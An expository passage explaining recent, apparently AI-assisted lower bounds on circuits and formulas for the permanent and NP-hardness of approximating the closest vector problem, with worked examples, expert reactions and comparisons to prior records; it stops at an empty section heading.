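*Approaching the chasm at depth four* (Gupta, Kamath, Kayal and colleagues, 2013) studies depth-four circuits whose intermediate results each have terms of a single degree and whose lowest multiplications have at most √n factors. It proves a lower bound for the permanent with an exponent of order √n. A bound whose exponent grows faster than √n log² n would settle the conjecture, because it would imply that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of any depth. The proved bound also holds for the determinant, which does have polynomial-size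 circuits, so the remaining logarithmic factors matter.

Much of the work on the permanent concerned a different quantity, the size of the smallest determinant that can represent it. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the permanent ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d), so size 2 is enough. In general, the entries may be any linear expressions in the variables, including constant terms. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives the best lower bound on this size as n²/2, which Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004. The best construction has size 2ⁿ − 1. A lower bound on the size of a determinant is not a bound on the number of gates, and it is a coincidence that the best lower bounds on both are of order n².

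### The theorem and its method

The new theorem applies to circuits without division. For every n of at least 2¹⁶, a circuit that computes the n × n permanent has at least

n²(log₂ log₂ n − 3)/144

gates. The chapter's bound for formulas has a different proof.

The proof counts multiplications, but not additions or multiplications by constants. It turns a circuit into a system of equations, then compares how many solutions the system has with how many a small circuit would allow.

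Suppose that k polynomials in k unknowns have only terms of degree e, and that the polynomials are all zero only when every unknown is zero. If we set them equal to k typical values, the system has exactly eᵏ solutions, by Bézout's theorem. For example, u² = 1 and v² = 4 have the four solutions (±1, ±2).

Suppose a circuit computes all k polynomials with q multiplications. If we introduce a new unknown for each product, every multiplication becomes an equation of degree 2, and the remaining equations have degree 1. Such a system has at most 2^q isolated solutions, so e^k ≤ 2^q and q ≥ k log₂ e.

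This bounds the number of multiplications needed to compute many polynomials at once, but the permanent is a single polynomial. Baur and Strassen's 1983 theorem extends such bounds to a single polynomial through its partial derivatives. If a circuit computes a polynomial with L multiplications, another circuit computes the polynomial and all its partial derivatives with at most 3L multiplications, however many variables there are.

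The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ shows how this works. A circuit can compute p = x₁x₂ and g = x₃x₄, and then pg, with three multiplications. Working backwards from the output, the derivative with respect to p is g, and the derivative with respect to g is p. The derivatives with respect to the four variables are therefore gx₂, gx₁, px₄ and px₃, which take four more multiplications. Computing the four derivatives separately would take eight. In general, going back through a multiplication adds at most two new ones, so the total is at most three times the original number.

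The derivatives of a polynomial of degree d have degree d − 1. If we can extract from them a system of k polynomials in k unknowns that vanish together only at the origin, then 3L ≥ k log₂(d − 1), and so

L ≥ k log₂(d − 1)/3.

We can test this on the sum of the 1,025th powers of 1,000 variables. Up to a constant factor, its partial derivatives are the 1,024th powers of the variables. These are all zero only when every variable is zero, so the sum needs at least 1,000 × 10/3 multiplications, or 3,334 after rounding up. Repeated squaring computes each power with 11 multiplications, so 11,000 are enough, and the lower bound is at most about 3.3 times too low.

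### Why the permanent cannot go in directly

If the derivatives of the permanent were all zero only at the origin, the argument would immediately give the bound n² log₂(n − 1)/3. OpenAI's walkthrough describes this as the model's first hope.

It fails because each derivative is the permanent of the matrix that remains after deleting one row and one column. If two rows of the original matrix are zero, at least one zero row always remains, so every derivative vanishes whatever the other n² − 2n entries are. The naive count of solutions can also be far too high. For the determinant of a 3×3 matrix, the naive count is 2⁹ = 512, but the equations for the derivatives typically have only two solutions.

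The proof therefore derives another polynomial from the permanent by fixing some entries of the matrix and replacing others with linear expressions. These substitutions add no multiplications. If they turn the permanent into a constant multiple of a polynomial P, any circuit for the permanent yields a circuit for P with no more multiplications.

The argument depends on the critical points of P, where all its first derivatives are zero. Suppose P has m variables, its terms all have the same degree, and its critical points form a set of dimension D. Then a random subspace of dimension k = m − D meets this set only at the origin. In three-dimensional space, for instance, a random plane through the origin meets a given line through the origin only at that point. On the subspace, k random combinations of the derivatives form a system of the required kind.

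For the permanent itself, k is at most 2n because of the matrices with two zero rows. This gives a bound of order n log n, which is below n². The proof needs a polynomial P whose degree grows with n and for which k is a fixed fraction of n².

### A polynomial with few critical points

The building block is a matching polynomial. For a matrix with t rows and s columns, it is the sum of all products of d entries in which no two entries share a row or column. A 3 × 3 matrix with d = 2 gives 18 products.

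In this small case, we can find the critical points by hand. The derivative with respect to the top-left entry is x₂₂ + x₂₃ + x₃₂ + x₃₃. If p_j is the sum of row j, this equals

(p₂ − x₂₁) + (p₃ − x₃₁).

The derivatives with respect to the other two entries of the first column are the corresponding sums for rows 1 and 3 and for rows 1 and 2. If all three sums are zero, each of the three differences must be zero, so each entry in the first column equals the sum of its row. The same reasoning applies to the other columns. Each row sum is therefore three times itself, so it must be zero, and so must every entry in the row. The zero matrix is thus the only critical point.

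For larger d, the derivatives still split into separate equations for each column, linked only by shared quantities. Each nonempty set of rows has one such quantity, computed by multiplying the entries of those rows within each column and adding the products over all columns. With t rows, there are 2ᵗ − 1 of these quantities, and the simplest are the row sums.

With the shared quantities fixed, the proof also fixes d − 2 numbers for each column. The equations then express the (d − 1)-th power of each entry in terms of lower powers, which leaves only finitely many possibilities for the column. The critical points therefore form a set of dimension at most

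2ᵗ − 1 + s(d − 2),

out of ts variables. This step divides by (d − 1)!, so for d of at least 3 it fails in arithmetic modulo 2, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.

The term 2ᵗ limits the number of rows t in a block to about log₂ n, so one block has at most about n log₂ n variables. To reach a fixed fraction of n², the proof stacks about n/(2t) blocks and adds their matching polynomials. The blocks share no variables, so a point is critical for the sum exactly when it is critical for every block, and the dimensions of their critical sets add. Multiplying the polynomials would not work, because all the derivatives of a product f₁f₂ vanish wherever f₁ and f₂ are both zero.

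### Fitting the blocks into one permanent

The sum has to come from a single permanent, since adding up separate permanents would say nothing about the cost of one. A four-by-four matrix shows how to do this for two blocks. Its rows are

(u, v, 1, 1), (w, z, 1, 1), (p, q, 2, −2) and (r, s, 2, −2).

Each product in the permanent takes two entries from the first two columns and two constants from the other rows. There are three cases:

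- If the top two rows supply the variables, their part is uz + vw. The constants left over have rows (2, −2) and (2, −2), and their permanent is −4 − 4 = −8.
- If the bottom two rows supply the variables, their part is ps + qr. The constants left over are all 1, and their permanent is 2.
- If one top row and one bottom row supply the variables, the constants left over have rows (1, 1) and (2, −2). Their permanent is −2 + 2 = 0.

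The permanent is therefore −8(uz + vw) + 2(ps + qr), with no terms that mix the blocks.

We can check the formula by setting all eight variables to 1, which gives −16 + 4 = −12. We can also compute the permanent by summing over the choices of two columns for the top rows. For each choice, the top rows contribute a factor of 2, and the bottom rows contribute twice the product of their two remaining entries. The six products of two numbers from 1, 1, 2 and −2 add up to −3, so the permanent is 2 × 2 × (−3) = −12, which matches the formula.

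This example has d = 2, so log₂(d − 1) is zero and the example gives no lower bound. For larger d, the proof replaces 2 and −2 with twice the d-th roots of unity, the complex numbers whose d-th power is 1. For d = 4, these constants are 2, 2i, −2 and −2i.

The reason they work becomes clear if we give each row i a marker zᵢ, with the rule that zᵢ² = 0, and turn each column of constants into a sum of markers. In the example, let y₁ = z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = z₃ + z₄. The two constant columns become y₁ + 2y₂ and y₁ − 2y₂, and their product is

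y₁² − 4y₂² = 2z₁z₂ − 8z₃z₄.

The coefficients 2 and −8 are the permanents found above, and no term contains markers from both blocks. With d-th roots of unity, the product of d such columns is y₁ᵈ ± 2ᵈy₂ᵈ, so every mixed term cancels again. The proof adds one block at a time in this way and shows that each block keeps a nonzero coefficient. Extra rows and columns make the matrix square and ensure that every nonzero product contains exactly d variables.

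The walkthrough describes an earlier version that linked one central block separately to each of the others. The final version links each new block to all the previous ones together.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

At n = 65,536, the smallest size the theorem covers, the proof takes d = 4 and t = 16. It uses 2,048 blocks, each with 16 rows and 32,772 columns. A block has 524,352 variables, and its set of critical points has dimension at most 65,535 + 65,544 = 131,079, about a quarter of the number of variables.

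Together the blocks have about 1.07 billion variables. The proof sets k to a quarter of that, 268 million, although these figures would allow three quarters. Since log₂ 3 is about 1.585, the permanent needs at least 142 million multiplications. The theorem states a weaker bound of n²/144, which is about 29.8 million here.

Both figures are far below the 4.29 billion gates that the circuit needs just to combine its inputs. The explicit bound exceeds n² only when log₂ log₂ n − 3 > 144, that is, when n > 2^(2¹⁴⁷), a number with about 5 × 10⁴³ digits. So the theorem doesn't improve on n² for any matrix that a computer could store, but it shows that no constant multiple of n² gates is enough for every n.

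The growth is slow because the bound contains the logarithm of the degree d, and d is only about a quarter of log₂ n. The degree can't exceed the number of rows in a block, and the 2ᵗ shared quantities keep that number near log₂ n.

### Why the argument fails for the determinant

The determinant of the same four-by-four matrix behaves quite differently. Subtracting the second row from the first and the fourth from the third turns four of the constants into zeros, and the determinant comes out as

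4((u − w)(q − s) − (v − z)(p − r)).

This is a single 2 × 2 determinant that mixes the two blocks. The construction collapses because of the same signs that make the determinant easy to compute.

No other substitution lets the method improve on the elementary bound for the determinant. The first derivatives of a determinant all vanish when the rank of the matrix is at least two below its size. OpenAI uses an earlier theorem about determinants to show that, for n ≥ 5, any suitable polynomial of degree above 2 obtained from an n × n determinant has k ≤ n − 1. The method can therefore give a lower bound of at most (n − 1) log₂(n − 1)/3 for the determinant, which is less than the elementary bound.

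An argument for Valiant's conjecture has to fail for every polynomial with polynomial-size circuits, not just the determinant. This argument does not fail for the sum of the n-th powers of n² variables, which meets all of the method's requirements but can be computed by repeated squaring with at most about 2n² log₂ n multiplications.

### How experts received it

In his August 2026 blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he personally found the circuit bound the most exciting of the ten results. Two commenters disagreed. They pointed out that Baur and Strassen's method already gave a bound of N log N for other polynomials, while the new bound is N log log N, where N = n² is the number of variables. One thought that many specialists could have applied the method to the permanent. The other called the application non-trivial but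 far from a breakthrough, and complained that the chapter gives too little credit for its techniques. The chapter cites Baur and Strassen where it first uses their theorem, but it doesn't mention Strassen's part in the degree argument until its closing survey.

Aaronson replied that if known techniques were enough, it was strange that the bound had stayed at n² for decades. One commenter answered that specialists had been working on the size of determinants and that nobody had been asking about circuits. The proof partly supports both sides. Its general method is classical, but the permanent does not satisfy the method's conditions, and the proof gets around this with a new combination of matching polynomials and roots of unity.

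### Later bounds and the distance to the conjecture

*An n² log log n Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (Guo, 2026) extends the theorem to circuits that may divide by any expression that is not identically zero. A degree bound from Strassen's 1973 paper covers such circuits. Better parameters also raise the constant from 1/144 to 1/12 for large n, and Guo shows that no choice of blocks can do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude produced the proofs under Guo's direction.

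Guo also obtained a bound of order n² log n, which grows faster. The new ingredient comes from a manuscript that OpenAI dated 24 September 2026. It raised the lower bound on the size of a determinant representing the permanent from order n² to order n³, even when the representation only has to hold in a limit. *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic, for Pfaffian representations* (2026) extends cubic bounds to systems such as arithmetic modulo 3.

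For circuits, the useful part of the September work is another substitution into the permanent. For large n, it leaves a polynomial with about n²/34,600 variables, degree about n/31 and a single critical point, at the origin. The degree is now proportional to n, so its logarithm is of order log n rather than log log n.

The constants in the bounds remain small. Guo compares the bounds with n²/2, an elementary lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions. The elementary bound holds because the permanent's matrix of second derivatives has rank n² at a typical point, and each multiplication or division adds at most 2 to that rank.

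| Lower bound | Explicit form | Exceeds n²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| August theorem | n²(log₂ log₂ n − 3)/144 | for n above 2^(2⁷⁵) |
| Guo, best choice of blocks | about n² log₂ log₂ n/12 for large n | first at n = 2²⁶⁷, among powers of 2 |
| Guo, September substitution | n² log₂(n/44)/119,790 | for n above 44 × 2^59,895 |

The September substitution gives the fastest-growing bound, but not the best one at every size. At n = 2²⁶⁷, where the best choice of blocks first gives more than n²/2, the substitution gives only about 0.002n².

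Guo's n² log n bound is also close to the best this method can give. The number k is at most n², the number of entries in the matrix, and substituting linear expressions cannot raise the degree above n. The method therefore cannot give a lower bound above n² log₂(n − 1)/3, so it cannot rule out a circuit with n^2.01 gates. The smallest known circuits for the permanent have exponential size.

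## The permanent and the size of arithmetic formulas

Lower bounds are easier to prove for arithmetic formulas than for circuits, because a formula cannot reuse intermediate results. The manuscript's fifth chapter raises the lower bound on the size of formulas for the n × n permanent from order n³ to order n⁴/log n.

The size of a formula is usually measured by its number of leaves, which is the number of times a variable or constant appears in it. For the permanent of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the formula ad + bc has four leaves, while Ryser's version, (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, has eight. The permanent of an n × n matrix depends on every entry, so any formula for it needs at least n² leaves. Similar reasoning gives a much larger bound for some other polynomials. For example, the sum of the N-th powers of N variables needs N² leaves, because each variable has to appear N times.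 The permanent contains no power above the first, so proving a bound above n² takes more than counting how often each variable must appear.

### The cubic record

In 1985, K. A. Kalorkoti proved a lower bound of order n³ for the determinant, which holds even for formulas with division. Pavel Hrubeš later observed that the proof also works for the permanent, according to *Lower bounds for the circuit size of partially homogeneous polynomials* (2013). The cubic bound remained the best known for general formulas for 41 years.

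Kalorkoti adapted Nechiporuk's 1966 method for Boolean formulas. The method is to divide the variables into blocks, prove that each block's variables must appear many times in the formula, and add up these lower bounds. No leaf belongs to two blocks, so none is counted twice.

Stronger bounds existed only for restricted formulas. In 2009 Ran Raz proved that formulas for the permanent and the determinant need n^(c log n) leaves, for some constant c > 0, if the two sides of every multiplication share no variables. General formulas can break this rule and cancel the unwanted terms later. For example, (x + y)(x + y) − x·x − y·y equals 2xy, although the two sides of every multiplication share a variable. Jerrum and Snir had proved an exponential bound for the permanent in 1982, but only for computations without subtraction.

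The new theorem has no such restrictions. For every n of at least 32, a formula for the permanent contains at least

- n⁴/(128 log₂ n) leaves labelled by matrix entries, if it uses no division
- n⁴/(192 log₂ n) such leaves, if it may divide by any expression that is not identically zero.

A formula with two inputs per gate has one fewer gate than leaves, so the theorem also gives half these numbers as bounds on the number of gates.

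### Independent coefficients

To measure how much a block of matrix entries matters, treat those entries as the variables and all other entries as part of the coefficients. Take the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), and let the block be the diagonal a, e, i. The permanent becomes

aei + (fh)a + (cg)e + (bd)i + (bfg + cdh).

Its coefficients are 1, fh, cg, bd and bfg + cdh.

The method counts how many coefficients are algebraically independent, which means that they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with constant coefficients. The polynomials z and z² are dependent because the second is the square of the first, while two separate variables z₁ and z₂ are independent. In the 3 × 3 example, the four coefficients other than 1 are independent.

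Counting different coefficients would not work, because a formula can make many of them from one ingredient. For example, (y₁ + z)(y₂ + z) equals y₁y₂ + z(y₁ + y₂) + z², where the coefficients z and z² are different but both come from z.

### Few leaves produce few independent coefficients

Suppose a formula has t leaves from the block. Most of its other parts can be arbitrarily complicated without affecting the count, because they enter the calculation only through a few combined quantities.

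On the path from a block leaf y to the output, the value keeps the form Ay + B as long as it is combined only with expressions that contain no block variables. For instance, (y·z₁ + z₂)·z₃ + z₄ involves four outside variables, but it equals (z₁z₃)y + (z₂z₃ + z₄), which has only two coefficients. A longer chain of such steps would also have only two.

New quantities matter only where two branches with block variables meet. The paths from t leaves to the output meet at t − 1 gates. Each of these gates combines two values of the form Ag + B, which brings in at most four outside quantities, and the last stretch before the output adds two more. All the coefficients are therefore built from at most 4(t − 1) + 2 = 4t − 2 quantities, so no more than 4t − 2 of them can be independent. If the block has I independent coefficients, then

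t ≥ (I + 2)/4.

This already gives the cubic record. The matrix splits into n diagonals that wrap around at the edge, each with n entries. Each diagonal has (n − 1)² independent coefficients, which gives the 4 found for n = 3. The formula therefore has at least n((n − 1)² + 2)/4 leaves, or about n³/4.

### Why the blocks should be short

Using full diagonals as blocks cannot give a bound above order n³. There are only n full diagonals, and the coefficients of each block are polynomials in fewer than n² other entries, so fewer than n² coefficients per block can be independent. A better bound requires more blocks, each still with close to n² independent coefficients.

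A block of k entries has at most 2^k coefficients, one for each choice of which entries appear in a product, so it needs at least 2 log₂ n entries to have n² coefficients. A product in the permanent never uses two entries from the same row, so k entries in one row have only k + 1 coefficients. Entries that share no row or column, such as consecutive entries on a diagonal, allow all 2^k combinations.

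The proof sets k = 2⌈log₂ n⌉. Its main step shows that a block of k entries on a diagonal has at least (n − k)² independent coefficients. For n = 2,000, the block has 22 entries and at least 1,978² = 3,912,484 independent coefficients, so the entries must appear at least 978,122 times altogether.

### A five-by-five case

*How the Ideas Came Together* illustrates the main step with two marked entries, y₁ and y₂, in a 5 × 5 matrix. With particular numbers filled in, its rows are

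(y₁, 0, 1, 2, 3), (0, y₂, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, w₁₁, w₁₂, w₁₃), (1, 2, w₂₁, w₂₂, w₂₃) and (1, 3, w₃₁, w₃₂, w₃₃).

As a polynomial in y₁ and y₂, the permanent has four coefficients: those of y₁y₂, y₁ alone and y₂ alone, and the part with neither variable. All four are polynomials in the w's.

A standard test for independence arranges the polynomials' partial derivatives in a square table, with one row for each polynomial and one column for each variable. The polynomials are independent if the table's determinant is nonzero for at least one choice of values of the variables. For z₁ + z₂ and z₁z₂, for example, the rows are (1, 1) and (z₂, z₁). The determinant is z₁ − z₂, so these two are independent.

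For the 5 × 5 matrix, the derivatives with respect to four of the w's, evaluated with every w equal to 1, are as follows.

| Coefficient | w₁₁ | w₁₂ | w₂₁ | w₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁y₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y₂ alone | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| y₁ alone | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The determinant of this table is 8, so the four coefficients are independent.

The entry 25, for example, comes from taking the derivative with respect to w₁₁, which removes the third row and the third column. Without y₁ and y₂, the top two rows can use only the last two columns, which contribute 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. The last two rows must then use the first two columns, which contribute 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the entry is 5 × 5 = 25.

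One factor of 5 depends only on which column the derivative removed, and the other depends only on which row. This separation makes the determinant easy to calculate, and the general proof achieves the same separation for millions of coefficients.

### The same step for large matrices

In general, k marked entries lie on the diagonal, leaving m = n − k other rows and columns. The proof needs m² coefficients, each labeled by a pair (α, β) of integers from 0 to m − 1.

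Each label (α, β) is written in binary, with half of the marked entries representing the digits of α and the other half the digits of β. The coefficient labelled (α, β) is the coefficient of the product of all marked entries whose digit is 0. For each marked entry whose digit is 1, its row must be matched with an outside column and its column with an outside row.

The proof then fills in the unmarked entries. Each outside column b gets its own number p_b, and the rows for the digits of α contain the powers p_b, p_b², p_b⁴, p_b⁸ and so on in that column. If α is 5, which is 101 in binary, the rows in use contain p_b and p_b⁴, whose exponents add up to 5. The outside rows get numbers q_a in the same way for β. After taking derivatives, the proof sets every entry where an outside row meets an outside column to 1.

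The derivative of the coefficient labelled (α, β) with respect to the entry in outside row a and column b is then a nonzero constant times

g_α(p_b) × h_β(q_a),

where g_α is a polynomial of degree exactly α and h_β one of degree exactly β. In the 5 × 5 case, g₀ is 1 and g₁(p) is 6 − p, which gives the factor 5 for the column with p = 1 and 4 for the column with p = 2.

The polynomials g₀, g₁, …, g_(m−1) include exactly one of each degree from 0 to m−1. Any linear combination of them with coefficients that are not all zero is a nonzero polynomial of degree below m, so it has fewer than m roots and cannot vanish at all m distinct numbers p_b. The table of their values at these numbers therefore has a nonzero determinant, and so does the table for the h's. The full m² × m² table combines these two and also has a nonzero determinant, so all m² coefficients are independent.

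In an earlier version, the model divided the outside rows and columns into two halves and linked them by a single entry that every surviving product had to use. This also separated the two factors but lost a constant fraction of the independent coefficients. Setting the outside entries to 1 keeps all of them.

### Packing the blocks

The remaining step is to fit many blocks into the matrix by cutting each of the n wraparound diagonals into blocks of k entries, leaving out any remainder. For n = 32, k is 10, so each diagonal gives three blocks. The 96 blocks cover 960 of the 1,024 entries.

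Different blocks may use the same rows and columns as long as they share no entry. If they also had to avoid each other's rows, at most n/k would fit. As it is, there are nearly n²/(2 log₂ n) blocks for large n, and each requires about n²/4 leaves. The total is close to n⁴/(8 log₂ n), which is 16 times the bound in the theorem. The theorem's constant is smaller because the proof uses simple estimates that hold from n = 32 onwards.

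The difference matters at realistic sizes. The table compares the stated bounds with the number of leaves that the proof gives before these estimates.

| Number of leaves | n = 32 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n³, for comparison | 32,768 | 8.0 billion |
| Full diagonals, without division | 7,712 | 2.0 billion |
| New theorem as stated, without division | 1,639 | 11.4 billion |
| New theorem as stated, with division | 1,093 | 7.6 billion |
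| Direct count from the new proof, without division | 11,712 | 176 billion |
| Direct count from the new proof, with division | 7,872 | 117 billion |

At n = 32, the stated bound with division is barely above the 1,024 leaves that any formula needs to include every matrix entry. The direct count is already better than the count from full diagonals at that size, and at n = 2,000 it is 88 times as large.

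All these numbers are far smaller than the sizes of the best known formulas. Ryser's formula has n² × 2^(n−1) leaves, or about 2.2 trillion at n = 32.

### Formulas with division

Division breaks the step that follows a leaf towards the output. If the formula divides an outside expression h by the current value u, the result h/u no longer has the form Au + B. It does have the form

(au + b)/(cu + d),

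and so does the result of any longer chain of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions by outside expressions. Multiplying a, b, c and d by the same factor changes nothing, so one can scale a nonzero one of them to 1 and record only three quantities.

A gate where two branches meet now brings in at most six quantities instead of four, and the last stretch adds three instead of two. The total is 6(t − 1) + 3 = 6t − 3, which is why the theorem has 192 instead of 128.

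The recorded quantities describe the output as a fraction P/Q, where P and Q are polynomials in the block variables, but the count concerns the coefficients of the permanent f itself. Since Qf = P, comparing the two sides term by term gives linear equations for the coefficients of f. These equations have only one solution, so ordinary arithmetic recovers the coefficients from the recorded quantities. For example, if (y² − z²)/(y − z) = y + c, then multiplying out and comparing the coefficients of y gives c − z = 0, so c = z.

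The numbers used to prove independence might make one of the formula's denominators zero. This does not affect the proof, because it substitutes them only into the coefficients of the permanent.

Kalorkoti's published theorem allowed division in formulas for the determinant. OpenAI cautions against reading it as a theorem about formulas with division for the permanent, which the new result explicitly covers.

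### Why the determinant gains nothing

Short blocks do not help with the determinant, because row operations compress its coefficients. Let W be the part of the matrix outside the rows and columns of the k marked entries. Subtracting suitable multiples of the outside rows from the marked rows makes every entry above W zero without changing the determinant. The determinant of the full matrix is then the determinant of W times the determinant of a k × k matrix with the marked entries on its diagonal.

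The other contributions to that smaller matrix form a k × k array S. Every coefficient of the block therefore comes from det W and the k² entries of S. With two marked entries, for example, the determinant is

det W × ((y₁ + s₁₁)(y₂ + s₂₂) − s₁₂s₂₁).

With k marked entries, at most k² + 1 coefficients can be independent, however large the matrix is. Two marked entries give only four coefficients, so the limit of 5 has no effect, and a case as small as the 5 × 5 matrix does not show the difference. Five marked entries give 32 coefficients, of which at most 26 can be independent. For n = 2,000 and k = 22, the limit is 485, while the permanent has at least 3,912,484 independent coefficients.

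OpenAI shows that any block of k entries in the determinant has at most nk independent coefficients. All the blocks together contain at most n² entries, so their counts add up to at most n³. Full diagonals already reach this order, so the method cannot improve on Kalorkoti's result for the determinant. Known formulas for the determinant have size n^(c log n) for some constant c, so its formula size is also an open question.

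### Two models, two proofs

The circuit theorem from the same chapter applies to formulas, since every formula is a circuit, but its bound of order n² log log n is far below n³. Its proof cannot use the extra restriction on formulas because it relies on Baur and Strassen's theorem about partial derivatives, which keeps the number of operations low by reusing intermediate results that a formula would have to recompute.

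The formula proof fails for circuits because it charges the cost to leaves. A circuit needs each variable only once, however often it uses it. Consider

c₀ + y(c₁ + y(c₂ + y(c₃ + y·c₄))).

As a formula, this expression has four leaves labelled y. A circuit can use a single input y for all four multiplications and still produce five independent coefficients. A longer expression of the same kind would produce any number of independent coefficients from that one input. Counting the gates where block variables meet would not fix the argument, because the same gate can be used for many blocks, so the requirements for each block could no longer be added together.

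### Earlier ideas and the limit of the method

Hrubeš and Joglekar had already used short diagonals in 2025. They packed about n²/log n blocks into the matrix, each with about log n entries, no two in the same row or column. They were studying how often variables must appear when the permanent is written as a determinant, and their bound was of order n^2.5/log n. OpenAI calls their work an especially close antecedent. The new parts are the proof that each short block has almost n² independent coefficients and the direct link to the leaves of a formula.

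With that ingredient, the method gives the largest bound it can, up to a constant factor. Let N be the number of variables, which is n² for the permanent. For a block of k variables, the polynomial has at most 2^k coefficients if no variable appears to a power above one, and at most N − k of them can be independent. Adding up over all blocks gives at most order N²/log N, which is the order of the new bound. Removing the logarithm for the permanent will therefore take a different argument.

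In *Quadratic Lower Bounds for Algebraic Branching Programs and Formulas*, Chatterjee, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied another polynomial, the sum of all products of N/10 different variables out of N. They proved that every formula for it has size of order at least N². Ben-Or had already found formulas of that size, so the order is exact. Before their work, the best bound for a polynomial in which no variable is raised to a higher power was N²/log N, and it applied to a polynomial designed to suit Nechiporuk's method. The permanent now has a bound of that order too.

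OpenAI's September 2026 lower bound on determinant size does not improve the result for formulas. Valiant showed that a formula can be turned into a determinant of about the same size, so a lower bound of order n³ on the determinant gives only order n³ for formulas. To settle Valiant's conjecture, a formula bound would have to grow faster than n^(c log n) for every constant c, because polynomial-size circuits for the permanent could be converted into formulas of size n^(c log n) for some c.

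## The closest vector problem: what was asked and how far hardness now reaches

The lower bounds for the permanent count operations, while the manuscript's seventh chapter proves that even approximating the closest vector problem is NP-hard.

### Lattices and codes

A lattice is the set of all points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, none of which is a combination of the others. The number of basis vectors is the lattice's rank, n. For example, (5, 4) and (7, 7) generate a lattice of rank 2 in the plane. It contains (2, 3), which is (7, 7) − (5, 4).

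The closest vector problem (CVP) asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target. For example, suppose the lattice consists of all integer combinations of (2, 3) and (7, 7), and the target is (3, 3), which is 3/7 of (7, 7). Rounding 3/7 to the nearest whole number gives 0, so the rounded answer is the origin, at distance 4.24. But the lattice point (2, 3) is at distance 1, and no lattice point is nearer. In the plane, switching to a basis of short vectors can avoid such mistakes. In high dimensions, nobody knows a fast way to find a good enough basis, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time.

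The nearest codeword problem is the counterpart of the closest vector problem for binary codes. Given a linear code and a target string, the task is to find a codeword that differs from the target in the fewest places. For example, the strings 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011 form a linear code, and the codewords nearest to the target 10101 are 11100 and 00111, which each differ from it in two places. It is easy to try all four codewords, but a code generated by 100 linearly independent strings has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

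Any linear code gives a lattice, which consists of the integer points that become codewords when you replace each even coordinate with 0 and each odd one with 1. In the example, the target becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and the nearest lattice points differ from it by 1 in two coordinates, so they are √2 away. In general, the distance from the target to the lattice is the square root of the number of places where the target differs from the nearest codeword. A hardness factor of n^c for codes therefore becomes n^(c/2) for lattices, so the exponents below come in pairs.

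Researchers state hardness of approximation for a gap version of the problem. The target is guaranteed to be either at distance at most r from the lattice or at distance more than γr, and the task is to decide which. An algorithm with approximation factor γ can tell the two cases apart, so if the gap version is NP-hard, approximation within γ is too.

### The record before August 2026

Both problems have been known for decades to be hard to solve exactly. Weisstein, in *Closest Vector Problem*, traces the result for codes to Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg in 1978 and the result for lattices to van Emde Boas in 1981. Those results left open the possibility of a fast algorithm that always comes within 1% of the best answer. Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk ruled that out in the 1990s by proving both problems NP-hard to approximate within every constant factor.

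For lattices, Dinur, Kindler and Safra raised the factor within which approximating the closest vector problem is known to be NP-hard in 1998. The final version, written with Raz and published in 2003, gives a factor of n^(a/log log n) for some constant a > 0. The proof relies on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen positions.

Computer scientists call this factor almost polynomial. The exponent a/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the factor eventually falls below every fixed positive power of n. The table uses a = 1 and base-2 logarithms.

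| n | Exponent 1/log log n | n^(1/log log n) | n^(1/10) | n^(1/400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1/4 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| 2^256 | 1/8 | 2^32 | 2^25.6 | 1.56 |
| 2^1,024 | 1/10 | 2^102.4 | 2^102.4 | 5.9 |
| 2^65,536 | 1/16 | 2^4,096 | 2^6,553.6 | 2^163.8 |

n^(1/10) equals n^(1/log log n) at n = 2^1,024. For n^(1/400), the two are equal when log log n = 400, where n has about 8 × 10¹¹⁹ digits.

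Before August 2026, the only proof that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a fixed power of n was Moshkovitz and Mukhopadhyay's, which relied on the unproved projection games conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which the value of one variable determines the value of another. It holds that telling fully solvable puzzles from ones where only a tiny fraction of the rules can be satisfied at once is NP-hard. For codes, Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues reported in *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* that, as of 2025, the best hardness result assuming only that P and NP differ was for arbitrary constant factors.

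### A fixed power of n

Astra proved that CVP is NP-hard to approximate within n^(1/400) and the nearest codeword problem within n^(1/200), where n is the lattice's rank or the code's length. The reduction goes directly from 3SAT to codes using polynomials over a finite field, and needs neither probabilistically checkable proofs nor the conjecture. According to Weisstein, it also gives a factor of n^(1/(200p)) for CVP when distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinate differences, for any fixed rational p ≥ 1 (p = 2 is ordinary distance).

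The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert discussed the result on 13 August in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). He said he would have guessed beforehand that hardness for a small fixed power was probably not even true. He called the reduction original and elegant, and said the specialists in codes he consulted had seen nothing quite like it.

The number 400 has no special meaning. Peikert recounted that a model raised the exponent to 1/28 just by choosing better numbers in the same proof. The exponent is larger when the reduction produces a shorter code or a wider gap between near and far cases. For a 3SAT formula of size s, OpenAI's reduction produces a code whose length n is about s^401, and the far cases are about s² times as far away as the near ones. Since s² is about the 200th root of s^401, the hardness factor for codes is n^(1/200).

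### Song's improvements

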